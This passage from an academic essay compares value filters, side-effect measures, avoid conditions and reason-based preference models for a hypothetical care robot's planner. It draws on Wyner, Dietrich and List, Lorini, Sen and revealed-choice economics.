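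A planner can do without a list if it changes as little as possible. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) count as a side effect any change in a proposition's truth value that the goal did not require. Losing the call button would count, but so would drying the floor. In the worked example, mopping on the way to the bedside has two side effects, since the robot is at the bedside and the floor is dry. Going straight there has only one, so a planner that minimised side effects would leave the floor wet.

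Klassen and colleagues recognise that this count does not distinguish bad changes from good ones, and also propose counting the goals that a plan prevents other agents from achieving. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil wherever it drives. If it takes the direct route to a factory, the oil stops a beaver and a raccoon from achieving any of three goals. A plan in which the truck cleans up some of the oil blocks only one. Applied to the care robot, this measure would count the problem with the call button, because the patient could no longer call a nurse. It would not penalise drying the floor unless someone needed the floor to be wet. The designer must supply a list of goals that other people might have, and the planner must compare plans to find the one that blocks the fewest, so it would be maximising again, at least over side effects.

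### Doing nothing

Waiting adds no propositions, so the filter has nothing to reject and waiting is permissible in every state and for every value profile. The definitions do not require an action to improve anything, even though Wyner and colleagues start from the idea that an agent acts to make the world more compatible with its values. Their program does reject waiting, but only because of the test that also prevents the robot from mopping afterwards.

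In a basic STRIPS model, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so waiting can't make matters worse. But in a real home, a pan left on a hot stove may catch fire. Lindner and colleagues add outside events that happen at fixed times, which lets them model a runaway trolley heading for five people. A designer could add a fire to STRIPS-VFR in the same way. But the fire would be an effect of the event, not of waiting, so waiting would still pass the filter.

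Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, based on Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not allow humans to come to harm through inaction. If a bad fact holds at the end of a plan, the plan is permissible only if no other plan would have prevented that fact. The robot would then have to turn off the stove if it could. The drawback is that the principle permits neither choice in the trolley problem, where someone can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one. Pulling the lever leaves one person dead who would otherwise have lived, and not pulling it leaves five dead who could have been saved.

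Weld and Etzioni raise several objections to what they call a "vigilant" agent, one that prevents people from harming themselves. The agent does not know what people are trying to do, so it may tidy up while they are still working. Weld and Etzioni expect users to find it extremely annoying. It might also neglect useful work because it spends all its time looking for dangers.

A narrower repair is to specify what the agent is expected to do and treat departures from that as actions. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures an action's harm relative to a default. Alice does not harm Bob by not giving him a set of golf clubs, because she has no obligation to give him any and the default is that she keeps them. For the care robot, the default after a missed dose could be a reminder. Waiting would then count as causing whatever harm the reminder would have prevented. This is probably the most practical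 option in a care home, where staff already write down much of what each patient needs. It would not help with a danger that nobody had thought to make the robot responsible for, and the staff would make many of the moral judgements themselves when they set the robot's duties.

### Harmless facts that are dangerous together

Suppose medicines A and B are each safe alone but dangerous together. The robot rates "the patient has taken A" and "the patient has taken B" separately, so the operators for giving A and giving B both pass the filter. The robot can then give the patient both.

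An example from Wyner and colleagues raises the same difficulty. They object to AATS+V, which rates whole transitions, on the grounds that one beer can promote happiness while eight lead to a hangover. But if each drink adds only the proposition "the agent has drunk a beer", their own filter accepts the eighth drink if it accepts the first. The designer would have to write separate propositions for different amounts.

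VFR's list of incompatible propositions is for propositions that can't be true together. A patient can take both medicines, so they don't belong on the list, even though listing them would stop the robot from giving both. If they were listed and the patient took B himself after the robot had given him A, the robot would have no consistent state to represent what had happened.

VFR's subjective knowledge base is a better safeguard, because nothing unacceptable may follow from it. If it contained a rule that A and B together endanger the patient, the agent could not keep both A and B in it. But the planner does not apply such rules to the states it produces, so this safeguard does not protect the agent's plans.

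One repair is to add an avoid condition, a formula that must be false throughout the plan (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, 2022). Here the formula would be "the patient has taken A and the patient has taken B". The simplest method is to discard every state in which the formula is true, but a planner may then waste time on states that can only lead to a forbidden one. Steinmetz and colleagues developed ways to recognise such states early, which often worked better than the simple method in a large experiment. Another approach is to translate the constraints into an ordinary planning problem. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) does this without writing out every instance of every action, which makes the translated problems far smaller.

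The designer still has to know which combinations are dangerous. With 100 propositions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, most of them irrelevant. A language model could suggest candidates, as in *Principles2Plan* (2025), a system in which a model helps turn high-level ethical principles into rules and then into planning code. Users review and prioritise the rules and check the code before the system produces a plan. This requires some knowledge of automated planning, so a nurse who could spot a dangerous pair of medicines might not be able to read the code.

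An avoid condition would also fail if the patient had already taken both medicines. The formula would be true from the start, so no plan could satisfy the constraint, not even one to call a doctor. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraint can express the same prohibition, but it handles this case better because it protects only conditions that hold when the agent receives its instructions. The robot would not be allowed to create the dangerous combination, but it could still call for help if it found that the patient had already taken both medicines.

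## Preferences derived from the properties an agent cares about

Someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. She may have known all along which dishes were healthy, so new information need not explain the change, although economists usually assume that only a person's information changes and her basic preferences stay the same. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain such cases with a model that combines selection with ordering. What an agent cares about determines which properties of the options are selected, and the agent ranks the options by those properties alone. Unlike a value filter, this selection never removes an option.

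### One weighing relation, several orderings

In this model, a property is something that an option either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. The salient properties are the ones the agent focuses on when it forms its preferences, and together they make up its motivational state, M. An option's bundle is the set of salient properties that it has. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks bundles, and the agent prefers one option to another when the first has the weightier bundle:

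x ≽ y in state M if and only if { P in M : x has P } ≥ { P in M : y has P }

The state can change from one occasion to the next, while the weighing relation stays the same.

The care robot's ratings can serve as properties. For example, the phone call has the properties "safety 4" and "privacy 1". Suppose the robot's weighing relation ranks bundles by the lowest rating they contain, and ranks empty bundles equally.

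| Salient ratings | Phone | Remind | Close | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | {safety 4} | {safety 2} | {safety 1} | Phone ≻ remind ≻ close |
| Safety and privacy | {safety 4, privacy 1} | {safety 2, privacy 2} | {safety 1, privacy 4} | Remind ≻ phone ∼ close |
| Privacy | {privacy 1} | {privacy 2} | {privacy 4} | Close ≻ remind ≻ phone |
| None | Empty | Empty | Empty | All tied |

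When only safety is salient, the robot phones the family. Once privacy is salient too, the phone call's bundle contains a 1, so the robot gives the reminder instead. The robot weighs bundles exactly as before, though someone who saw only the two choices might think it now cared less about safety.

Changing which properties are salient does not always change the ordering. If the weighing relation puts safety first, the robot would phone the family whether or not privacy was salient.

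*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) extends the model to risk by giving each bundle a number and ranking lotteries by their expected number. Suppose a bundle's number is its lowest rating, and the robot again chooses between the reminder and a lottery over the phone call and the closed case. With only safety salient, it prefers the lottery when the phone call is likely enough, as it did under the safety-first ordering. With both values salient, the phone call and the closed case each score 1, so the lottery scores 1 whatever the probabilities, and the robot always prefers the reminder.

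### Two axioms and a theorem

The 2013 paper uses two axioms to connect an agent's orderings across its different states:

- Axiom 1: the agent is indifferent between two options that have the same salient properties.
- Axiom 2: if more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those options stays the same.

The theorem also requires that if states M and N are both possible for the agent, then so is M ∩ N, the state that contains only the properties common to both. Given this condition, the agent satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates its orderings in every state.

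Such a weighing relation guarantees that the axioms hold. Options with the same salient properties have the same bundle, so neither can outweigh the other. Adding salient properties that neither option has leaves both bundles unchanged.

The other direction takes more work, because the agent's ranking of two bundles might depend on the state or on the options that happen to have them. Suppose that x has bundle S and y has bundle T in state M, while x′ has S and y′ has T in state N. The proof compares the two pairs in the state M ∩ N:

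1. Every property in S and T belongs to both M and N. Moving from M to M ∩ N therefore drops only properties that x and y both lack, and by Axiom 2 the preference between x and y stays the same.
2. For the same reason, moving from N to M ∩ N preserves the preference between x′ and y′.
3. In M ∩ N, x and x′ both have exactly the bundle S, so the agent is indifferent between them by Axiom 1. It is also indifferent between y and y′, which both have T.
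4. Because the ordering in M ∩ N is transitive, the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when it weakly prefers x′ to y′.

Any pair of options with these bundles therefore gives the same answer, and that answer defines how S weighs against T.

Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then begins to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux wine, which gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he reverses his preference even though neither restaurant serves wine. They reply that a second property, "the food is sophisticated", must have become salient, and that one of the restaurants has it.

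This is plausible, but freely adding properties, like freely redescribing options, could explain away any counterexample. Dietrich and List point out that even a loose limit on the properties leads to a testable prediction. If at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 bundles, so the agent can never sort its options into more than eight levels.

### Properties that interact

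The weighing relation ranks whole bundles, so it can handle two medicines, A and B, that each help the patient alone but are dangerous together. The designer can rank {A} and {B} each above the empty bundle, and the empty bundle above {A, B}. No set of weights for the separate properties could produce this ranking, because A and B would each need a positive weight, which would make their sum positive too. Dietrich and List treat additive weights as a special case of their model.

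The drawback is size, since 20 properties can form about a million bundles but need only 20 additive weights.

Interactions can also be undesirable. Suppose the robot could phone a neighbour with the medical details, and that this call has a safety rating of 2 and a privacy rating of 1. When only safety is salient, the robot prefers phoning the family, which has a safety rating of 4. When privacy becomes salient too, the lowest rating in each bundle is 1, so the calls tie. The robot seems to have no reason to lose its preference, since the two calls are equally bad for privacy.

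A stricter axiom would prevent this by requiring the preference between two options to stay the same whenever each newly salient property belongs to both of them or to neither. But it would also rule out the sensible ranking of the medicines. When only A is salient, taking both medicines ranks above taking B alone. Once B is also salient, the preference has to reverse, even though the patient takes B either way. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, so that a property's effect can depend on which others are present.

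The weighing relation can even contain a cycle while every ordering it produces is transitive. In the 2013 paper's example, a buyer can choose between three cars: a Monster Hummer that is fast and big, a Sports Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Family Hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. Her weighing relation ranks "fast" above "big", "big" above "environmentally friendly", and "environmentally friendly" above "fast". The whole cycle never appears in any one state, because every car has two of the properties. If all three properties are salient, she is indifferent between the cars. Dietrich and List prove that the weighing relation can always be transitive if, for every consistent combination of the possible properties, some option has exactly those properties. In this example, that would require, among others, a car that is fast but neither big nor environmentally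 friendly.

The cycle does cause trouble if the menu affects which properties the buyer attends to. Suppose she attends only to the properties that distinguish the two cars she is offered. The Beetle and the Hybrid are both environmentally friendly, so she compares "fast" with "big" and chooses the Beetle. By the same reasoning, she chooses the Hybrid over the Hummer and the Hummer over the Beetle. A dealer who offered her the cars two at a time could exploit her in the same way as the stamp collector with cyclic preferences can be exploited.

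### Salience that depends on the context

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, let context affect choice in their model. A context includes the menu and may include other circumstances, such as background music. A salience function assigns a set of salient properties to each context, and the agent chooses an option with the weightiest bundle of these properties. They require that two contexts with the same context properties have the same salient properties, so that a theorist can't invent unexplained changes of mind.

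The properties themselves can now involve the context:

- option properties do not depend on the context, such as a yoghurt's being low-fat;
- relational properties depend on both the option and the context, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display;
- context properties are the same for every option in the context, such as a menu's including premium brands.

The context can influence a choice by changing which properties are salient (context-variance) or by being part of what the agent cares about (context-relatedness). Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with four dinner guests choosing fruit from a basket, where it is polite not to take the last fruit of its kind. The basket holds two small apples and a big banana, and the host may add a small chocolate-covered pear.

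| Guest | Salient properties | Choice without the pear | Choice with the pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Size and politeness | Apple | Apple |
| Coco | None, but size when there is chocolate | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Size and politeness, but only size when there is chocolate | Apple | Banana |

One weighing relation fits all four guests. It ranks every polite bundle above every impolite one. When two bundles don't differ in politeness, it ranks larger fruit above smaller fruit. Pauline and William differ only because the smell of chocolate makes William forget his manners.

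William takes an apple rather than the banana from one basket and the banana rather than an apple from the other, so no ordering of the fruits fits his choices. *Choice via Dual Ownership (2026)* handles such reversals with two rankings. In one of its models, a particular one of them determines the choice whenever the menu contains an option from a special set. Dietrich and List's model requires only one weighing relation, but the theorist must also specify what is salient in each context.

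Dietrich and List associate context-variance with limited rationality and context-relatedness with more sophisticated choices, though they allow exceptions. The distinction is useful for designing the care robot. Suppose privacy is salient only when a visitor is in the room. When no visitor is there, the robot considers only safety and phones the family with the medical details, although the call reveals just as much as it would with a visitor present. A better design would always keep both values salient and add the relational property "a visitor can overhear", which a spoken reminder has only when a visitor is present.

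### Moral theories and a duty not to lie

A moral theory can have the same structure, with the properties that ought to matter replacing those that actually motivate an agent. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a theory by a function that gives the morally relevant properties in each context and a weighing relation over bundles of properties. An option is permissible if its bundle of relevant properties weighs at least as much as that of every available option.

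This representation covers rules that no ordering of options can express. In an example from Sen, politeness forbids taking the biggest piece of cake, so the medium piece is permissible when there is a bigger one, but not when the only other piece is small. A single relevant property, "the biggest piece on offer", is enough to represent the rule if the empty bundle of properties ranks above the bundle containing it.

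Dietrich and List's treatment of rights shows how to represent a duty not to lie. Under one theory they discuss, agents should minimise violations of rights, so bundles with fewer violations rank higher. Under a stricter theory, only the empty bundle, which contains no violations, outweighs any other, and an option that violates a right is never permissible.

Suppose the care robot has phoned a patient's daughter about a missed dose, and the patient asks whether it did. The robot can admit the call, which will upset him, or deny it, which is a lie. Several theories are possible:

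| Theory | Relevant properties | Weighing | Permissible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only comfort matters | Upsetting | Empty bundle > {upsetting} | Deny |
| Comfort outweighs honesty | Upsetting, lie | {lie} > {upsetting} | Deny |
| Honesty outweighs comfort | Upsetting, lie | {upsetting} > {lie} | Admit |
| Absolute duty not to lie | Lie | Only the empty bundle outweighs anything | Admit |

The two middle theories differ only in the weights they give to the same properties. The last two agree in this case but can differ in others. For example, if the robot had only two prewritten replies to choose from, both false, the theory that puts honesty first would permit whichever upset the patient less, while the absolute duty would permit neither.

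Being a lie is a relational property because it depends on more than a reply's words. A robot's reply "I did not phone your daughter" is a lie only if the robot phoned her. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if all its relevant properties are option properties, so a duty not to lie is non-consequentialist by their definition. They also classify as non-consequentialist a satisficing version of utilitarianism that permits any option whose total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Whether an option meets this standard depends on which other options are available, whereas meeting a fixed minimum of total welfare would be an option property.

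A designer can use the representation to find out whether two people disagree about which properties matter or about how much weight each one should get, but not to find out who is right. With a long enough list of properties, such as "being this option in this context", the representation can reproduce any set of moral verdicts, so a theory's fit with the format is no reason to accept it.

### Are the salient properties reasons?

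Dietrich and List wanted to connect the economics of choice with the philosophy of reasons, and they describe salient properties as an agent's reasons for its preferences. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) found a large gap between the two fields despite their work. In *Dietrich and List on reasons* (2023), Wolfgang Schwarz does not object to most of the model, which he regards as a version of multi-attribute utility theory with attributes that vary between situations. But he doubts that it is a model of reasons.

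Schwarz first asks what makes a property salient. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only cup colour is salient would predict the same choice, although the colour is not a reason for it. He suggests that Dietrich and List could define the salient properties as the agent's reasons, but then they could not explain reasons in terms of salience.

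Schwarz also argues that some reasons are not salient properties. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but the walker prefers the outcome because she stays dry in it, not because it is raining. Schwarz therefore distinguishes what ultimately matters to an agent from the facts that suggest an option will promote it, and he thinks the model includes only what ultimately matters.

Swapping the cups can help show whether someone cares about colour or taste. If the tea came in red cups and the coffee in blue ones, someone who cared about colour would switch to tea, while someone who cared about taste would still take the coffee. Dietrich and List recommend, as far as possible, treating a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choices, and they would also use evidence such as verbal reports. In a simple program, the designer can check directly which properties the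 comparison uses. These tests avoid circularity because they do not define salience in terms of reasons.

The best reply to the umbrella example appeals to how the model treats risk. Rain makes it more probable that the walker will get wet without an umbrella, so the model represents rain in the probabilities and staying dry in the bundle. Dietrich and List similarly distinguish deliberation that changes an agent's information from deliberation that changes what motivates it. But they don't apply this distinction consistently in their examples, because they also count the availability of coffee at a café as a reason for going there. Schwarz is right that their salient properties do not include everything people ordinarily call a reason.

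The care robot needs both kinds. "The patient has missed a dose" is like the rain, because it affects what each option is likely to do for the patient's safety. If the designer listed it only as a salient property, it would belong to every option's bundle and might make no difference to the choice.

Schwarz's objection to the link with attention is also harder to answer. Someone can notice the colour of a cup without it affecting their preferences. Dietrich and List allow that a property may be salient because the agent uses it as a criterion for forming preferences. This handles the cup example better, but it comes close to defining a salient property as one that gives the agent a reason. With a program, the difficulty disappears only because the designer can inspect the criteria it uses.

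### Adding a value in the logic of evaluation

Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, derives preferences from values without a weighing relation. An agent's values are propositions that it considers valuable, so a concern such as safety has to take the form of a definite statement. Among the states the agent considers possible, state v is at least as good as state w exactly when v satisfies every value that w satisfies:

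w ⪯ v if and only if Sat(w) ⊆ Sat(v)

Here Sat(w) is the set of the agent's values that are true in w. If each of two states satisfies a value that the other does not, the agent cannot compare them.

Suppose the care robot has the single value "the safety rating is at least 2". The phone call and the reminder satisfy it, but the closed case does not, so the order is phone ∼ remind ≻ close. The designer then adds the value "the privacy rating is at least 2", which the reminder and the closed case satisfy. The reminder now satisfies both values, so it is better than both other options. The phone call and the closed case each satisfy a different value, so the robot can no longer compare them.

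Under Lorini's formula, an agent that adds a value gives up every judgement that a state without that value is at least as good as a state with it. (His prose summary gives the opposite direction.) Adding a value can therefore change a comparison in only two ways. A tie can become a strict preference, or a strict preference can become a gap, where neither state is judged at least as good as the other. A strict preference cannot reverse, whereas in Dietrich and List's model it can, as when making privacy salient moved the reminder above the phone call.

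Lorini also shows how values can lead to an action. Two robots need to charge their batteries, but an obstacle blocks the charging station. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other. Letting the other clear the obstacle alone would be exploitation. If each robot's values are consistent, it can rationally choose to help remove the obstacle but not to leave the work to the other.

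The inclusion rule can rank options wrongly when values interact. Lorini describes Mary, who values inviting Ann to a party and values inviting Bob, but not inviting both, because they have just split up and would embarrass the guests. His logic allows her to hold exactly these values, but his definition makes a party with both friends better than a party with only Ann, because it satisfies two of her values instead of one. Mary could add the value "the guests are comfortable", but this would only make the two parties incomparable. Giving values different weights, which Lorini leaves to future work, would help if comfort could outweigh an invitation. In Dietrich and List's model, she could rank the bundle {Ann, Bob} below {Ann} and {Bob}.

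## Whether a value filter is an ordering in another form

Wyner and colleagues offer the value filter as an alternative to a preference ordering because it compares each rating with a required level and never compares one proposition with another. That describes the procedure correctly, but a robot can choose exactly as if it were following an ordering even when its program contains none. Whether filters and orderings lead to different choices is therefore a separate question.

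### Two levels, many orderings

Suppose the care robot requires at least 2 on both privacy and safety, so the reminder passes, while the phone call and the closed case fail. Assign 1 to each option that passes and 0 to each that fails, and let x ≽ y exactly when x's number is at least as high as y's. This relation is complete and transitive, and the reminder is best on every menu that includes it. The same construction works for any fixed filter, meaning one that passes or fails each option regardless of the menu.

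The filter and the two-level ranking give different results only when every option on the menu fails the filter. If the robot can only phone the family or close the case, the filter rules out both options, while the ranking ties them and so permits both.

Many finer orderings produce the same filter. In Wyner and colleagues' example, p2, p3 and p4 pass and p1 fails. If ties count, p2, p3 and p4 can be ordered in 13 ways, so 13 orderings put all three above p1. An agent that greatly preferred p2 to p4 and one that preferred p4 to p2 could have the same acceptable set. An ordering doesn't determine a filter either, because the designer still has to decide how low an option can rank and still pass.

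Suppose the robot requires a rating of at least 1 on privacy and at least 2 on safety. The reminder and the phone call pass, and the robot chooses whichever available one has the higher privacy rating, so it gives the reminder if it can and otherwise phones the family. The single ordering remind ≻ phone ≻ close leads to the same choices from every menu on which something passes. In general, such an ordering keeps the ranking of the passing options and puts all the failing options below them in any order. The best option on a menu is then the best passing option, if there is one. If the designer also ranked the failing options, for use when nothing passes, one ordering would match her robot on every menu.

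### Weighted sums and smallest margins

No weighted sum of the robot's ratings puts the reminder first, because each weight would have to be at least twice the other. This doesn't mean that the filter is beyond the reach of utility functions, because a weighted sum is only one kind. Another uses an option's margins, which are its ratings minus the required levels, and takes the smallest:

u(x) = the minimum, over all values v, of r(v, x) − W(v)

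With both required levels at 2, the results are as follows.

| Option | Privacy margin | Safety margin | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone the family | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Close the case | 2 | −1 | −1 |

An option passes the filter exactly when its utility is at least 0. Values marked "?" are left out of the minimum, and an option with no values left can have any fixed utility of 0 or more. A sum also works if the designer first replaces each rating with 1 when it meets the required level and 0 when it doesn't. The reminder then scores 2, the maximum, and the other options score 1. The raw sum fails because the phone call's surplus of 2 on safety makes up for its shortfall of 1 on privacy.

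The smallest margin gives a finer ranking than the filter. If the robot required only 1 on each value, all three options would pass, but the reminder would have a utility of 1 and the others 0. The finer ranking requires the extra assumption that a step of privacy and a step of safety are comparable in size. The filter depends only on whether each margin is negative.

### Plans that end in the same state

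In the planning example, p1 (the floor is wet) is unacceptable, and the initial state is {p1, p2}. Three of the plans that ordinary STRIPS permits end in the same state.

| Plan | After the first action | At the end | STRIPS-VFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2, O3: go to the bedside, hand over the tablets | {p1, p2, p3} | {p1, p2, p3, p4} | Allows it |
| O1, O3′: mop on the way, hand over the tablets and spill the water | {p2, p3} | {p1, p2, p3, p4} | Blocks it |
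| O2, O3′: go to the bedside, hand over the tablets and spill the water | {p1, p2, p3} | {p1, p2, p3, p4} | Blocks it |

A ranking of end states has to treat all three plans alike, so it cannot match the planner. Ranking whole sequences of states would separate O2-O3 from O1-O3′, but not from O2-O3′, which goes through the same states. The planner blocks O2-O3′ only because "the floor is wet" is on the list of things O3′ adds, even though the floor was already wet.

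A ranking of whole plans does match the planner. It again needs two levels, with plans whose operators add only acceptable propositions ranked above all others. Alternatively, the designer could make O3′ add a permanent record, "the robot has spilled water", and rank end states by whether they contain it. In both cases the ordering must depend on what the robot did as well as on the outcome.

### Whether the planner is consequentialist

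Wyner and colleagues call their planner "consequentialist" because it evaluates the consequences of actions rather than the actions themselves. The label fits awkwardly, because when the floor is already wet, O3 and O3′ lead from the same starting state to the same resulting state, yet the robot is allowed to use one and not the other. Describing the theory as act-based doesn't resolve this, since O3 and O3′ are each a single act.

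Wyner and colleagues could reply that spilling water on a wet floor makes it wetter, so a more detailed list of propositions would show a difference in consequences. This reply works for water but not for other cases. Suppose the unacceptable proposition is "the family knows the medical details" and a nurse has already told them everything. If the robot phoned with the same details, the family would learn nothing new, but the filter would still block the call, as a duty of confidentiality might.

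Dietrich and List's definition of consequentialism allows only properties of the options themselves to matter, so whether the planner is consequentialist depends on what counts as an option. It is consequentialist if the options are plans, because containing a forbidden operator is then a property of the option itself, but not if they are end states. The label is therefore defensible only if "consequences" includes the robot's own acts, which many readers will not expect.

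### Filters that change with the menu

In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. She takes apple A if the basket holds A and B, but takes nothing if it holds only A. Her filter is not fixed, because A passes on the first menu and fails on the second.

The guest's choices break a condition that every ordering satisfies. Economists call it condition α, and it requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Orderings satisfy it because an option that is at least as good as everything on the larger menu is also at least as good as everything on the smaller one. She chooses A from {nothing, A, B} but not from {nothing, A}, so no ordering of these three options can produce her choices. A fixed filter followed by a ranking can't produce them either, since it would make the same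 choices as some ordering.

Condition α is necessary but not sufficient for an agent's choices to fit some preference relation. Dietrich and List cite a result by Marcel Richter (1971) that gives the exact requirement. The agent must choose x from a menu if, for each option y on that menu, she has chosen x from some menu that also contained y. Even then, the relation may not be transitive. For it to be transitive, she must satisfy a stronger condition, such as the weak axiom of revealed preference. For an agent who picks exactly one option from each menu, the axiom requires that if she ever picks x when y is available, she never picks y when x is available.

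Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The example of the guest supports his argument, because her two choices look contradictory only to someone who doesn't know the rule she is following.

A designer could restore a fixed filter by rating "the guest has taken the last apple" separately from "the guest has taken an apple and left one". This is reasonable for a rule about last apples. But if the designer rated each option separately for every menu, the filter could fit any choices, just as an ordering over freely redescribed options can.

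### Filters made of excuses and filters made of inattention

Economists who study menu-dependent filters in people usually combine the filter with one stable ordering. *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) models a person who picks her favourite among the options she can justify to herself. A rationale is an account of which options are better than others, and she can justify an option if at least one of her rationales puts it above everything else on the menu.

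In their example, Dee would most like to see a movie, then to stay at work, then to visit a relative in hospital. She has two rationales. In one, her work is pressing, so work comes first. In the other, it isn't, so the hospital comes first, then the movie, then work. When she can choose only between work and the movie, she can justify either, so she goes to the movie. When she can also visit the hospital, no rationale puts the movie first. She can then justify only work or the hospital, so she stays at work. Her choices violate condition α even though her preferences haven't changed.

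The theory still rules out some patterns of choice, because it assumes that an agent who can justify an option on one menu can also justify it after other options are removed. The theory fits any pattern of choices among three options but not every pattern among four. For example, it rules out choosing x from {x, y}, y from {x, y, z} and x again from {x, y, z, w}.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, start from the problem that a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results may miss the product she would have liked best. Their model requires that removing an option she isn't paying attention to leaves the set of options she considers unchanged. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) describe this as a fundamental property of inattention. It allows an observer to infer both attention and preference from a change in choice. Suppose she picks x, but picks something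 else once y is removed. If she had been ignoring y, removing it would have made no difference, so she must have considered y and preferred x to it.

A fixed value filter meets both conditions, as long as something passes, but other filters may meet only one or neither.

| Filter | Options stay admitted on smaller menus | Removing an excluded option changes nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value filter | Yes | Yes |
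| Consider every jam if there are three or fewer, otherwise only the first on the shelf | Yes | No |
| Never take the last fruit of its kind | No | Yes |
| Never take the most comfortable chair | No | No |

The chair rule, another of Sen's examples, forbids taking the most comfortable chair available. If someone removes that chair, the second most comfortable is no longer admissible. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theory excludes this kind of constraint, although it is easy to understand.

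### What choices reveal about the mechanism

Without some condition on the filter, choices reveal nothing about preferences. As Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, one can always claim that a person picked an option because she ignored all the others. The conditions help only if they are true of the person, and one of them is false of Sen's guest. She takes apple A when B is also in the basket, but takes nothing when A is alone. An observer who assumes the rationalisation theory must infer that she could justify taking A in both cases, and will wrongly conclude that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple. The attention model avoids this mistake, but under it the observer cannot tell whether she prefers taking nothing or wants the apple and failed to notice it when it was alone.

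Cherepanov and colleagues find the same difficulty in an experiment that Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. People could watch a movie alone or with someone in a wheelchair. They disproportionately chose to sit with that person when both rooms showed the same movie, and to sit alone when the movies differed. They may have wanted to avoid the person and needed an excuse.

To see why this doesn't follow, suppose someone chooses movie 1 alone over movie 2 alone, movie 2 alone over movie 1 with company, and movie 1 with company over movie 1 alone. When offered all three, which Snyder and colleagues didn't do, she watches movie 2 alone. Two different people would make exactly these choices.

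| Preferences, best first | What she cannot justify |
|---|---|
| Movie 1 alone, movie 2 alone, movie 1 with company | Watching movie 1 alone when she could watch it with company |
| Movie 1 with company, movie 1 alone, movie 2 alone | Anything except movie 2 alone, when both that and company are available |

Only the person in the top row wants to avoid the company. The bottom row would no longer fit if a researcher had evidence that the subject could justify joining the person in the wheelchair even when another movie was showing, but these choices cannot provide that evidence.

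A person's own account can sometimes help decide between theories that predict the same choices. The economist Thomas Schelling went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia, found two on sale and left with neither, although he would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that he couldn't explain to himself why one was better than the other. A theory that buyers overlook products when there are more of them has the same mathematical form, so it fits his choices equally well. But Schelling told the story himself, so he presumably knew that both encyclopedias were there.

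A fixed filter is even harder to detect, because the choices contain no reversal to explain. Suppose every menu in the care home includes calling a nurse, an option that passes the filter. One robot requires 2 on privacy and safety and prefers the reminder to the nurse. Another has no filter and uses the ordering remind ≻ nurse ≻ phone ≻ close. The other three options may each be present or absent, which makes eight menus. Both robots give the reminder on the four menus that include it and call the nurse on the other four. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend choosing, from the models that fit the choices, the one with the fewest constraints. Here that would be the ordering without a filter, which correctly describes only the second robot.

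The two robots may choose differently in new situations. If the nurse can't be reached and the only options are to phone the family or close the case, the robot with the ordering phones the family, while the robot with the filter has no acceptable option. They may also differ if a patient agrees to let his family know everything, which would raise the phone call's privacy rating to 3. The call would then pass the filter, but the robot with the ordering would still rank it below contacting the nurse if its ordering were a fixed list of named actions. Dietrich and List point out more generally that explanations can fit the same choices and still lead to different predictions in new contexts.

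Such differences can refute a particular ordering, but not the hypothesis that the robot follows some ordering. If its designer had ranked the failing options as well, an ordering over options described by their ratings would match the filter robot in all of these situations. Someone would have to read the program or observe it running to tell whether it was filtering options or comparing them. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, some economists already record what people would choose if they suddenly had to stop searching. If the robot were interrupted after examining only the phone call, it would have a best option so far if it was comparing options, but no option if it was filtering them, because it would have rejected the call.

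## When no option passes or no ranking decides

Suppose the care robot's loudspeaker breaks, so it can't remind the patient aloud. It can still phone the family, which rates 1 for privacy and 4 for safety, or close the case, which rates 4 for privacy and 1 for safety. The required level is still 2 on both values, so neither option passes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Value filter | Neither option passes |
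| Dominance | Neither option ranks above the other |
| Safety first | Phone the family |
| Privacy first | Close the case |
| Sum, equal weights | A tie at 5 |
| Lowest rating | A tie at 1 |

When the acceptable set is empty, the designer learns that every option falls below a minimum she set. She wouldn't learn this from the safety-first ordering, because the robot phones the family just as it would if the call were harmless. But she can't tell from the empty set which failure is less bad, or whether either is serious. She may also have set a level too high, rated an option wrongly or given the robot too few options. Rejecting every other option also has practical consequences, because waiting always passes the filter in Wyner and colleagues' planner. The robot would do nothing, and nobody would hear about the missed dose.

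Dominance can leave a gap even between two excellent options. If one is rated 4 and 3 and the other 3 and 4, both pass the filter, but dominance does not rank them. The designer's rule lets the robot pick either option in a tie, so she needs a way to tell a tie from a gap.

### The small-improvement test

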